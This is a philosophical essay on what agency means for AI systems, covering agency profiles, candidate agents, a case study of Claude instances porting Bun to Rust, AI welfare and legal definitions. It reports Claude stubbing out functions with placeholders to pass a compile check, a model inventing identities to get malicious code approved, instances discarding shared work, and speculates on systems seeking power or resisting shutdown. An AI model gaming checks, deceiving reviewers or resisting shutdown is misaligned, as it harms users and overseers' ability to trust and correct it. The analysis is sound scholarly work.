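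| Intelligence | Understanding and reflecting on what one does | Doing what would take intelligence in a person |

Given these meanings, Floridi's and Barandiaran's claims could both be true. Floridi claims that language models do things successfully without understanding them. Barandiaran claims that they do things that would take intelligence in a person, although they don't maintain themselves and have no norms of their own.

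Two disagreements remain after this translation. One is whether a system could do so much without understanding anything, which depends partly on what researchers find inside the models. The other is whether a system's actions can be its own if it has nothing at stake. Word choice also has consequences. Barandiaran and Almendros think dismissive descriptions of language models lead people to overlook both the dangers and the benefits. Hattiangadi worries more that people will treat the models as agents and trust them too much.

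Van Lier raises another objection to Floridi's claim in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. Because a user has to write a suitable prompt, check the text and ask for corrections, the text is a joint product of the user and the model, and this partnership involves plenty of intelligence. The objection is strong for the chatbots of 2023 but weaker for a language model agent that works through a long task and corrects its own mistakes, though a person usually still sets the task.

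As van Lier also points out, Floridi and Sanders began with a sense of "agent" so broad that it does not distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake, because both transform their surroundings. They narrowed it before discussing moral agents. Still, in the broad sense, the word "agent" is not very informative without an adjective such as "moral" or "rational".

A similar difference in how words are used explains why Longin concludes that AI systems meet all three conditions of *Defining Agency*. On Longin's reading, a system is an individual if an observer can distinguish its hardware or software from its surroundings and it can interact with them. It is the source of its interactions if it uses computing resources on them, and it has norms if someone has programmed it to reduce errors or earn rewards. *Defining Agency* requires more for each condition. Longin has therefore shown that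 AI systems have goals in the minimal sense, but they may still lack biological agency.

### Agency profiles

An agency profile describes a system by its level on several dimensions. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five, most of them with a lower and a higher level:

- Goal-directedness: at the lower level, a system seeks out certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict or understand it. At the higher level, it chooses actions by combining separate information about what they lead to and how valuable those results are.
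- Autonomy: at the lower level, a system can start behaving without anyone prompting it. At the higher level, it also relies heavily on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.
- Efficacy: a system has none if a person must carry out whatever it recommends. It has a little if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises, and a lot if it achieves its goals in the physical world without help or monitoring.
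- Planning: a system has some if it has learned that one outcome can be worth pursuing for the sake of a later one. It has more the further ahead it can plan.
- Intentionality: a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and can endorse or revise them.

For Dung, agency requires goal-directedness, because the other abilities have no purpose without a goal. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock over furniture without help, but Dung would not call it an agent. The other four dimensions are independent of one another, so a system could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest.

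A profile doesn't always tell us which of two systems has more agency. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the levels of systems *A* and *B* on dimension *i*, then on Dung's account *A* has more agency than *B* only if

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for all five dimensions, and } a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one}$$

The cat and the language model agent in the Lyon example show how two systems can fail to be ranked in this way. Dung doesn't score either of them in full, but the definitions suggest something like this:

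| Dimension | Cat | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Probably higher level | At least lower level |
| Autonomy | Higher level | None, if it waits for a request |
| Efficacy | High | Low: it changes a calendar, and the user can step in |
| Planning | Some | Probably more than the cat |
| Intentionality | No sign of reflecting on reasons | Unclear: it states reasons, but they may not guide it |

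The cat ranks higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning, so neither has more agency than the other. If we asked only whether each is an agent, we might answer "yes" for both and miss these differences.

The profile also shows which changes would alter the scores. If the user set the agent to look for cheaper trains every morning, it would arguably gain some autonomy, although the model would be the same. If she took away its access to the calendar, it would lose its efficacy. Its planning, by contrast, depends mostly on the model. So a language model agent's agency depends on both the people who train it and the people who deploy it.

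Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they have no efficacy, even though they score high on the other dimensions. This is right if it means that they can do less without help, though it may seem harsh. It would be wrong to conclude that they are less able to decide what should happen to them, and scoring intentionality separately helps to prevent that mistake.

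Chai and Railton, in a working paper updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the actions available.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and using one's resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: using representations and goals to assign an expected value to each available action.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
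5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and completing a series of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six capacities more or less without outside control.

Unlike most of Dung's dimensions, these capacities depend on one another. A system can't have expectations without representations and goals, and it can't learn from a surprise if it expected nothing. Chai and Railton think that the capacities work together as a "functional kind", a kind defined by what its members can do rather than what they are made of. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. The larva of a sponge can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a coral reef. The capacities are also limited in a robot vacuum cleaner that learns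 the layout of a room and checks how dusty the floor is. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided we keep their limits in mind.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile AI agents to help governments and companies decide how closely to supervise them. The profiles use four properties: autonomy (acting without outside direction or control), efficacy (having effects on the environment), goal complexity (how complicated the goals are that a system can pursue), and generality (the range of tasks and settings it can handle). They adapt their autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At level zero, a system can act only as the person in charge dictates. None of the four properties requires mental states like a human's, since a robot may cross a room without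 having anything like a person's beliefs about the room.

Generality matters for supervision, though neither of the other two lists includes it as a separate item. AlphaGo plays go superbly and does nothing else, so it needs much less supervision than a weaker system that can send emails, write programs and move money.

All three accounts include autonomy, but they define it differently. Suppose a language model agent receives one request and then works unattended for six hours. On Dung's account, it lacks even the lower level of autonomy because it needed the request, but on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, it may have a good deal because nobody guided its steps. Profiles therefore don't end disputes about words, but they make it easier to see which word is in dispute. They also depend on which dimensions are chosen. None of the three lists includes self-maintenance, so a bacterium and a robot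 that moved in the same way could have the same profile. Defenders of the biological conception would say that the profile left out the most important difference between them.

### Whether agency has a threshold

A common objection to profiles is that they don't tell us where the line is between things with agency and things without it. The publisher's description of Ferrero's handbook calls this one of the most basic distinctions we draw. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that the line matters because we treat agents differently. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. We trust people rather than just relying on them as we do on machines, and we expect the people we trust to understand why some things are wrong.

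Dung has an answer to the objection as it stands. Since the other four dimensions presuppose goal-directedness, a system is an agent if and only if it has at least the lower level of goal-directedness. This excludes tables and pocket calculators but includes all living things and chess programs, which is too broad for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. They want a threshold that humans and higher animals pass, that a machine could also pass, and that doesn't require life or consciousness.

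In their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the range of ways it can interact with its surroundings, which can grow as it learns), and its environment. The agent's actions and goals must also change all three in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open other things.

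For this reason, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think we can predict an agent's behavior only up to a point. Anyone who knows cats can guess roughly what a cat will do in a kitchen, but whether this cat goes for the mug depends on its past experience. Single-celled organisms fall below the threshold because their responses depend on what kind of organism they are, not on what the individual has learned.

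In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models fell short too, because people prepared them for particular tasks and decided what they should learn. They found the design of a simulated town, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023, more promising. A language model controlled each inhabitant, starting from a paragraph describing the character. The system recorded each character's experiences and used them to plan what the character did next. Inside the simulation, these characters fit the model of agency, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

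Language model agents that keep notes from one task to the next now have something like an accessible history outside a simulation. It is harder to establish whether they form new goals. The model in Fourie's example, which invented identities to get malicious code approved, seems to have formed aims that nobody gave it, but one could also describe those aims as means to the goal it already had. The capuchin's case is somewhat similar, since the monkey may be cracking things open to see whether they contain food.

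The threshold is also less sharp than it looks. The receptors of *E. coli* keep a record of the last few seconds, so a cell's past affects what it does next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that this isn't learning, but learning also comes in degrees. People can treat agents differently without drawing a single line. Parents trust a four-year-old with a plastic cup but not with a kettle. When people need a yes or no, as with the right to vote, they can set a threshold for that purpose without claiming that everyone changes suddenly at that age.

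### Whether one property unifies all cases

*Agency as a functional kind* looks for a property that explains why agents share their other features, much as having 79 protons explains gold's colour and density. It proposes the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which let an agent work out what would happen if it did something without having to do it. This would explain why agents can plan by comparing outcomes in advance, find another route when something blocks their way, and be surprised when an outcome isn't what they expected.

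The proposal works well for the four-year-old and fairly well for the cat, if the cat anticipates where a bird will land. A company models outcomes when its staff forecast how a price cut would affect sales. A language model agent may do so when it rejects a train because the journey would clash with an appointment. But the thermostat has no model of outcomes. If *E. coli* has a model of anything, it covers only the present and the recent past, since nothing in the cell compares tumbling with swimming on. The property therefore unifies only the more complex cases. A definition of "model" broad enough to cover the bacterium would explain much less about the cat.

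Treating agency as seven interlocking capacities, as Chai and Railton do, avoids this difficulty because a system can have some of them and lack others. However, no single property then explains the rest.

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency emerges when people treat something as an agent and hold it accountable, so whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the setting. They therefore reject the search for a property inside an individual that researchers could locate or measure. They cite an experiment in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also draw on languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists evidence of whom speakers regard as agents. They add that a company has an incentive to persuade the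 public that its models are agents, because the public may then blame the model for harm instead of the company.

The warning about blame is a good one, as the Canadian airline's defence of its chatbot showed. The social view also fits legal agency, since a company can sign contracts only because a legal system lets it. But people can be mistaken about what is an agent, as anyone who took Heider and Simmel's triangles for living things would be. And a cat would keep finding new routes to a bird even if everyone stopped regarding the cat as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the social view for a similar reason, insisting that the status of AI systems can't be left to convention.

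Timaite and Castelle could reply that calling the cat's flexibility "agency" is itself a social decision. It is, but the flexibility doesn't depend on that decision, just as gold's density doesn't depend on what people decided to call it. Social practices determine what we demand of a being and whom we hold to account, but not whether a being can pursue a goal or understand a demand.

### The six cases compared

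Goal pursuit is the best candidate for what most kinds of agency share, but the other conceptions don't build on it in a single sequence. Self-maintenance and acting for reasons each add something to goal pursuit, and neither requires the other. Moral agency, in the sense of being answerable, builds on acting for reasons. The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do, not a further level of agency, and we can apply it to systems of every kind.

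In the table below, "disputed" means that people disagree about a case even when using the same conception. Longin's claim about AI systems rests on weaker conditions than the biological conception, so it doesn't make the biological column disputed. The column for reasons concerns the simplest way of acting for a reason, which doesn't require reflection.

Some disputes about whether something is an agent are about which test to use. The thermostat and *E. coli* pass tests based on feedback and persistence, but do badly when an experimenter changes the effects of their actions. Whether the cat acts for reasons is disputed because Davidson thought that beliefs require language. Which kinds of agency the company has depends on whether its procedures give it reasons and responsibilities of its own, and on whether its income and staff make it self-maintaining.

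The language model agent's cells are the most disputed. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) lists several grounds for ascribing beliefs to AI systems: they may be disposed to act as believers do, they may have the right internal representations, or the intentional stance may simply be a useful way to describe them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects that AI systems are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally understood them. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that AI systems lack such states, so the question remains open. The moral column is closer to settled. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that even if we define agency by what a system can do, a system is a moral agent only if others can hold it responsible, and that AI systems fail this test. Floridi and Sanders would still count some adaptive software as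 moral agents, because they separate moral agency from responsibility.

| | Minimal | Biological | Intentional stance | Acting for reasons | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes (disputed) | No | Barely | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No |
| Four-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Company | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) |
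| Language model agent | Yes (disputed) | No | Yes (disputed) | Unclear (disputed) | No (disputed) |

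## Choosing a conception to classify an AI system

The right conception of agency for classifying an AI system depends on the decision being made, and so does the evidence worth collecting. People rarely need to know whether the system is an agent on every conception. A manager deciding whether to let a language model agent delete old files needs to predict what it will do with that permission, but doesn't need to settle whether it has beliefs. If it deletes the wrong files, a judge deciding who should pay needs to know who installed it and what they could have foreseen.

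| Question | Conception that answers it | Evidence needed | Irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Minimal agency or the intentional stance | Whether ascribing a goal predicts its behaviour, especially when someone changes what its actions lead to | Whether it is alive or conscious, or has goals of its own |
| How dangerous is it? | Minimal agency, with a profile of its autonomy, efficacy and planning | What it has access to, how long it works unsupervised, and whether it finds ways round obstacles | Whether it is alive, conscious or to blame |
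| Who must answer or pay for harm? | Moral agency for blame, legal agency for liability | Who built, deployed and supervised it, what they could have foreseen, and whether the system itself can understand a demand | Whether its maker calls it an agent |
| Do its interests count? | Rational agency, if agency can make a being's interests count at all | Whether it has feelings, or desires that it can reflect on and endorse | How useful it is, and whether anyone can hold it responsible |
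| How did agency arise in nature? | Biological agency | The chemistry of simple organisms and the history of life | How well a language model performs tasks |

Knowing that a system pursues a goal isn't enough to judge how dangerous it is. Dung considers the danger that an AI system might gather power as a means to some other goal. The system would need a goal and, probably, the ability to plan many steps ahead. Autonomy and efficacy matter because if a system depends on people to prompt it or carry out its recommendations, they can stop when they notice it working against them. A system that could revise its own goals would be harder to predict but might also reject a harmful goal, so it is less clear whether this ability would make it more dangerous. Dung adds that low scores don't make a system safe, since people can use it to hurt others, or it might deceive the people it depends on.

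Assigning liability sometimes requires no conception of machine agency. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if they took every precaution, and the court doesn't need to decide whether the tiger acted for a reason. A legislature could treat the owners of AI systems the same way.

Language models are poor evidence about how agency arose in nature because they learned from text written by people, who were already agents. A biologist can learn much more about this from *E. coli*.

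### Which thing is the candidate agent

When people say that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a program, they might mean the trained model, one running instance of it, the character it presents, the model together with its tools, or a group of instances. These have different abilities. A model without tools can't delete a file, and a group of instances can finish a job that is too long for one instance.

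David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the things we talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. This leaves open whether it really believes anything. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the main candidates that Chalmers considers:

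- The model is the mathematical function that its design and trained parameters define. Chalmers rejects this candidate because a function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different conversations.
- A physical instance is the hardware running the model. One step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.
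- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. However, some services switch between models partway through, so a user could be talking to two virtual instances without noticing.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another. Chalmers prefers this candidate because it lasts for the whole conversation.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. On many accounts, people remain the same person over time because their memories, beliefs and character carry over. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the model's parameters connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a conversation partner to persist. He calls the appearance of a lasting partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

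Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over than the transcript. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it stores intermediate results that it uses when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the calculation at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. A different model that took over the conversation would normally have to start again from the text. This is a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

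The reply has a weakness, because the stored results depend entirely on the text and the model's parameters. An operator could erase them, have the model recalculate them from the transcript, and continue the conversation as before. Birch could therefore say that they add nothing to what he had already counted. Beckmann and Butlin could answer that how one step actually causes the next matters, not whether someone could rebuild the connection. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the interlocutor's survival depend on a technical detail that doesn't affect what the interlocutor says.

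The character is another candidate. Developers train models to behave like a helpful assistant, and the same character appears in millions of conversations. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave malevolently on unrelated subjects, as if it had adopted a different character. They have traced such traits to patterns in the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a mind might belong to a character, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. They still regard the virtual instance as a strong candidate.

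*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations with LLMs and leaves out experience. This objection is fair if the question is whether a system can suffer, but it matters less if the question is what the system will do or who should be held responsible for it.

The best candidate can also vary with the question. A user who wants to predict the next reply should consider the character and the conversation so far. A security team should consider the model with its tools, and any other instances it can communicate with, because the harm the model can do depends on what it can access. A court can usually start with the product a company released, without deciding how many minds, if any, it contains.

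### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, about 50 automated workflows, each directing many instances of Claude, translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in unusual detail. Sumner had an interest in the project's success, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in use, but not the details of how Claude wrote it.

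Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At the busiest times, about 64 instances worked at once. Sumner watched the workflows, read much of the code, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

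The group of instances, together with its tools and workflows, is the most natural candidate for the agent that did the translation, because each instance handled only part of the work. We could also include Sumner, but then the group would have a human member, and it would be no surprise to find that it had reasons and responsibilities.

On the minimal conception, the group was an agent because it persisted in pursuing a goal. Within two days of the first full round of automated tests, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. But much of this persistence came from the workflows, which kept running the tests and handing out whatever still failed. The group also didn't always pursue the goal Sumner intended. When he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile (to be accepted by the software that translates Rust for the computer), Claude replaced some faulty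 functions with placeholders. That would have satisfied the request without giving him a working program. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. To find out whether a single instance also pursues goals, one could give it a failing test without a workflow and see whether it keeps trying. If it stopped after one attempt, we should attribute the persistence to the workflow.

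Sumner adopted the intentional stance when he designed the reviews. He wrote that "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted", so he had instances that couldn't see the writer's reasoning look for mistakes. They caught many real ones, so ascribing a want to the writer was useful to him. It might not have been necessary, since the writer's behavior could also be explained by a model's tendency to keep producing arguments for code it has just argued for. Sumner doesn't report a comparison with reviewers who had seen the writer's reasoning. If those reviewers had found just as many mistakes, we would have less reason to say that the writer wanted anything.

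There is some evidence that the reviewers acted for reasons. One of them objected that the new code would free a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and that the other part would then free it again. The objection was correct, and the fix followed from it. But the reviewers had been told to assume the code was wrong, so they would probably have objected to something anyway. A better test would be to change the other part of the program so that it no longer used the memory, and see whether the reviewer dropped this objection. If not, the reviewer probably hadn't objected for the stated reason.

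Decision theorists would ask whether the group chose consistently. Its writers and reviewers had opposed aims, so, like a company's board, the group needed a procedure for turning their disagreements into a decision. The group would not be a consistent chooser if it accepted a piece of code on one run and rejected the same code on the next. We can't tell from Sumner's account whether this happened.

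The group of instances is most clearly not an agent under the biological conception. Claude Code runs on Bun, and if the instances had failed to rebuild Bun in Rust, it would have kept running on the old version. People also decided whether to use the new version, which Claude Code has run on since June 2026. The work was still a little like a cell renewing its membrane, because the instances were rebuilding part of the software that runs instances like them. The classification would change if such a group regularly had to repair its own software and find its own computers to keep existing.

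The group wasn't a moral agent or a legal one. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and approved the result. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. One appeared only in the released version, because Rust leaves out certain checks there and one of those checks contained an important instruction. If that fault had cost a customer money, a court could have asked whether Sumner's testing was reasonable for a change of about a million lines. To treat Claude as a moral agent as well, we would need evidence that it understood what users could fairly expect of it and could act on that understanding. No legislature has made Claude a legal agent, though one could do so without such evidence.

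The port was risky in some ways even with a careful engineer in charge. Early on, several instances shared a folder and used commands that set aside or discarded unsaved work. Sumner told them not to use such commands. He later put technical limits on the computing resources the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times. To assess how dangerous the group of instances was, one would want to know what else it had access to and whether it could have released the new version without him. If it could have, it would have needed much stricter controls, even though its mind would have been the same.

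### Whether agency can make an AI system's interests count

None of this settles whether anyone could wrong the instances that translated Bun. Most philosophers who write about the question look for consciousness, but agency might also matter. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients by about 2035. They offer one argument from consciousness and a separate one from what they call robust agency, which runs as follows:

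1. Robust agency is enough to make a being a moral patient.
2. Certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems will soon plan, reason and choose in these ways.
4. Therefore some AI systems will soon be moral patients.

Long and colleagues don't claim that the premises are true, only that there is a realistic chance that they all are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient, and a 30% chance that near-future systems will have it. If these chances are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. That might justify minor precautions, though perhaps not refusing to run projects like the Bun port. Long and colleagues ask companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. They also warn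 that people could do serious harm by neglecting beings that matter or by making sacrifices for things that don't.

The argument needs more than minimal agency, so Long and colleagues set aside thermostats and simple programs that learn to play noughts and crosses. Robust agency covers intentional and rational agency, the two upper levels of Sebo's ladder, and adds a reflective level between them, at which a being endorses or rejects its own attitudes. Their scheme doesn't mention self-maintenance, so lacking a metabolism wouldn't rule out an AI system.

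A being without experiences might still have interests. On one theory of welfare, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. Suppose a woman wants her letters to stay private, and someone publishes them after her death. Many people think this harms her, although she never experiences it. If frustrated desires can harm someone who doesn't feel the frustration, perhaps they can also harm a system that feels nothing.

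The example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the woman was conscious when she formed the desire, and her privacy mattered to her then. Someone can accept that she is harmed without accepting that a being that has never felt anything could be harmed too. Defenders of the argument need a reason to think that desires matter even when their owner has never had any feelings about them.

Reflection might provide such a reason. On a view Birch has discussed, a being that examines and endorses its interests has come to care about them. Dung uses this idea to explain how intentional agency might give a being interests that count, but doesn't commit to agency being enough. Pursuing a goal isn't enough on this view, because the goal may not matter to the system pursuing it. Planning would add long-term interests, which might help explain why killing a being that plans is worse, but only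 if its interests already count. A critic could adapt Gary Watson's objection to Frankfurt and ask why endorsing a desire should matter if the desire itself doesn't.

Later work also challenges the argument. Formosa and colleagues reject its opening premise outright, insisting that only conscious beings can be moral patients. Semler denies that existing systems have mental states, which would mean they aren't yet robust agents. Beckmann and Butlin raise the problem of identifying which entity would be the patient. They cite a view that a being needs reasonably coherent desires before anything can be good or bad for it. On that view, a model that appears to have different desires in different conversations is a poor candidate for having interests, but a single conversation may be a better one.

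This affects how many patients there could be. If any interests in the Bun port belonged to the model, there was at most one patient, but if they belonged to virtual instances, there were at least as many candidates as instances running at once, and each might have lasted only as long as its task. We would have more reason to take the instances' interests seriously if the same desires guided an instance across many kinds of task, and if it could reject a desire and then stop acting on it. Asking the instances wouldn't settle the matter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence.

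### What "AI agent" means in technical and legal documents

Most technical definitions of "AI agent" describe minimal agency, sometimes with additional abilities. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition is even broader, because it requires only perceiving and acting.

In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) take three conditions for their definition, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, from Floridi and Sanders, and a fourth, normativity, from Barandiaran and colleagues. Like Longin, they read normativity more weakly than *Defining Agency* does, and accept any system whose behaviour follows specific goals, including goals set by users. They conclude that systems built on large models meet all four conditions. This is consistent with their approach, because they classify business software by what it does and state that their definition doesn't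 require mental states. But a reader who recognises the source of the normativity condition might think they are attributing biological agency to chatbots.

Cheong and colleagues quote some looser definitions, one of which describes AI agents as "Autonomous software programs that perform specific tasks". That would include a program that backs up a computer every night. The organisers of a workshop planned for 2027 use a stricter definition that includes goal-directed autonomy, reasoning and the use of tools. The instances that translated Bun would probably meet it, but the backup program wouldn't.

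Policy documents tend to emphasise how much a system can do without supervision. The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can plan, adapt while carrying out multi-step tasks, and affect its environment with little or no human oversight. This is minimal agency with high levels of planning, autonomy and efficacy, which suits a report about risk. The European Union's AI Act defines "AI system" rather than "AI agent", but its definition is also closest to the minimal conception because it mentions objectives and varying levels of autonomy.

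The American uniform law on electronic contracts defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. The program needn't pursue a goal or adapt to anything, so one that accepts every order under $50 would count.

### From "agentic" to responsible

Since these definitions say nothing about answering for one's conduct, it is a mistake to infer from them that a system is responsible for what it does. The mistaken inference goes like this:

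1. This system is an agent.
2. Agents are responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore this system is responsible for what it does.

The system may be an agent in the technical sense, and moral agents may be responsible for their actions. But unless "agent" means the same thing in both claims, it doesn't follow that the system is responsible. The airline that described its chatbot as responsible for its own actions made roughly this mistake, since being able to answer customers didn't make the chatbot capable of taking responsibility for a false answer.

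The word "autonomous" makes the mistake easier to make. One philosopher quoted by Cheong and colleagues moves from questions about blame to intelligent systems "otherwise known as agents", and from agents to autonomy, but ends the passage by asking for a clearer account of action and agency. A backup program is autonomous because it runs without supervision, but when philosophers say that an autonomous person can deserve blame, they mean that she governs her own conduct. "Responsible" is ambiguous too. An office that makes an agent "responsible" for translating letters has given it a job, but someone in the office still has to answer for a bad translation.

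A California law blocks one use of this inference. Since January 2026, people sued over harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen it. This seems right, because what they could have foreseen is relevant to their responsibility, whereas they may be the ones who left the system unsupervised.

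Greater autonomy can change which people are responsible for what an AI system does, even if the system isn't a moral agent. If a car drives itself, some of the responsibility for its accidents may reasonably move from the person in the driving seat to the manufacturer, because more of the duty to take care falls on the manufacturer.

### From "not alive" or "not conscious" to harmless

People also make the opposite mistake of arguing that a system can't be dangerous because it lacks a demanding form of agency. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and compared it to a toaster. If the biological conception is right, being alive may be necessary for having intrinsic goals, but a system can still do harm in pursuit of a derived goal. The model that invented identities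 to get malicious code approved was working on an exercise that people had given it, and the fact that it wasn't alive would not have protected a maintainer who approved the code.

John Searle made a more careful argument about consciousness in a 2014 review of books about the future of computing. He granted that unconscious computers could fly planes and win at chess. But he thought real malice requires consciousness, so he didn't consider it a real danger that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill us by themselves. Even if he was right about malice, a machine doesn't need it to kill people. An autopilot set to the wrong altitude can fly a plane into a hill, and a system that treats people as obstacles to its goal can harm them without hating them.

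Andreessen and Searle are partly right. Animals fight partly because evolution gave them drives to survive and reproduce, and a machine need not have such drives. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly suggest that a lack of intrinsic goals may make language models safer. But a system can still have a reason to keep itself running that derives from its task. An agent told to monitor a website for a month will fail if someone switches it off after a week, and a capable planner might try to prevent that. Researchers can test whether a particular system would do this by studying its behaviour, without first finding out whether it is alive or conscious.
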